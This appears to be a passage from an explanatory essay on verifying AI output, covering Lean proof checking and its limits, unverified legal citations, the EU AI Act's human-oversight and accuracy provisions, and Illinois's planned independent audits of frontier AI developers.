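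To check a proof with Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and a complete, step-by-step proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Lean lets authors leave marked gaps in unfinished work, but a short command lists every axiom and gap a theorem depends on.

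If Lean's kernel accepts a proof and the proof uses only the standard axioms, the formal theorem follows from those axioms, however unreliable the author is. A system that produced 99 faulty proofs for every sound one would be slow, but its accepted proofs would be as good as anyone else's. The reader can run Lean on her own computer, so she doesn't have to take the developer's word for the result. The kernel might contain a bug, but it is small enough for specialists to examine closely, and other people have written separate checkers for the same proofs.

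Lean cannot establish that the formal theorem means what its name suggests. Suppose someone defined the permitted calculations to include additions but not multiplications. It would then be true, and easy to prove, that no short calculation produces the permanent, since even *ad* + *bc* requires multiplying. Lean would accept the proof, and the author could still label the theorem "VP ≠ VNP". A reader therefore has to compare the definitions and the final statement with what mathematicians mean by the problem. This takes expertise, but far less than following the whole proof, because the reader can ignore every step in between. Many specialists know what the definitions should be because the problem is famous, and non-specialists can rely on them to check, as patients rely on doctors to check a scan.

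Few of the reports that overseers receive can be checked this way. A proof checker needs a claim that can be stated exactly and follows from definitions, and "change 417 is safe to install" is partly a claim about attackers, other programs and the company's computers. An engineer could prove that the login code accepts only the correct password, but the proof would not reveal that another part of the program writes every password into a file that all employees can read. To rule that out, the engineer would have to think of it and add it to the formal statement, and do the same for every other way the program might be unsafe. Proof can make some parts of the manager's software much more trustworthy, but somebody still has to judge whether the proven properties are enough to make it safe.

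In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) ask what can replace a proof checker in other fields. They rank formal verifiers highest, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments, with human judgement and the opinions of AI models near the bottom. They also examined 24 AI research systems, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or run records available that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small, but outside checks should be relatively easy in computing because there is no laboratory to rebuild.

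The legal cases show that an easy check is not enough if it relies on a busy person to do it. A mathematician who publishes a Lean proof can expect readers to run the checker, but the lawyers in these cases could file a brief without anyone looking up the citations first. Courts could have their filing software search for every cited case and flag any it can't find. That would catch most invented cases, but not cases that are misdescribed or left out.

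### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the Act's main provision on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

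These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The manager's coding system is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 may never apply to her.

By itself, Article 14 mostly creates duties. Telling people about automation bias is unlikely to achieve much, since general warnings had little effect in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. An employer can also train an overseer and give her authority without anyone knowing whether she can tell a true report from a false one. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately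 confirmed it. This rule requires people to check each match, and it can work because a person can compare two photographs.

The Act comes closer to providing evidence in Articles 13 and 15, which require the provider to state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. An overseer would at least have a figure for reliability. For most high-risk uses, however, the provider may assess its own compliance, so the figure may come from a company that gains if it is high. The overseer also cannot tell from a single figure how the system performs on her own mix of cases.

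Illinois has chosen a different approach with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. Unlike a duty of care, an audit can produce findings from someone other than the developer. How much these findings help an overseer will depend on what the auditors examine. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they manage severe risks. If the Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its framework, they could pass the developer even if its system was wrong about one payment change in five.

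Such an audit could still give the manager more reason to believe the developer's published results, if the auditors confirmed that the developer had run its tests as described. She would also need results for tasks like hers and for the version she uses. The company that sold her the system may be too small for the law to cover, even if its product runs on a large developer's model.
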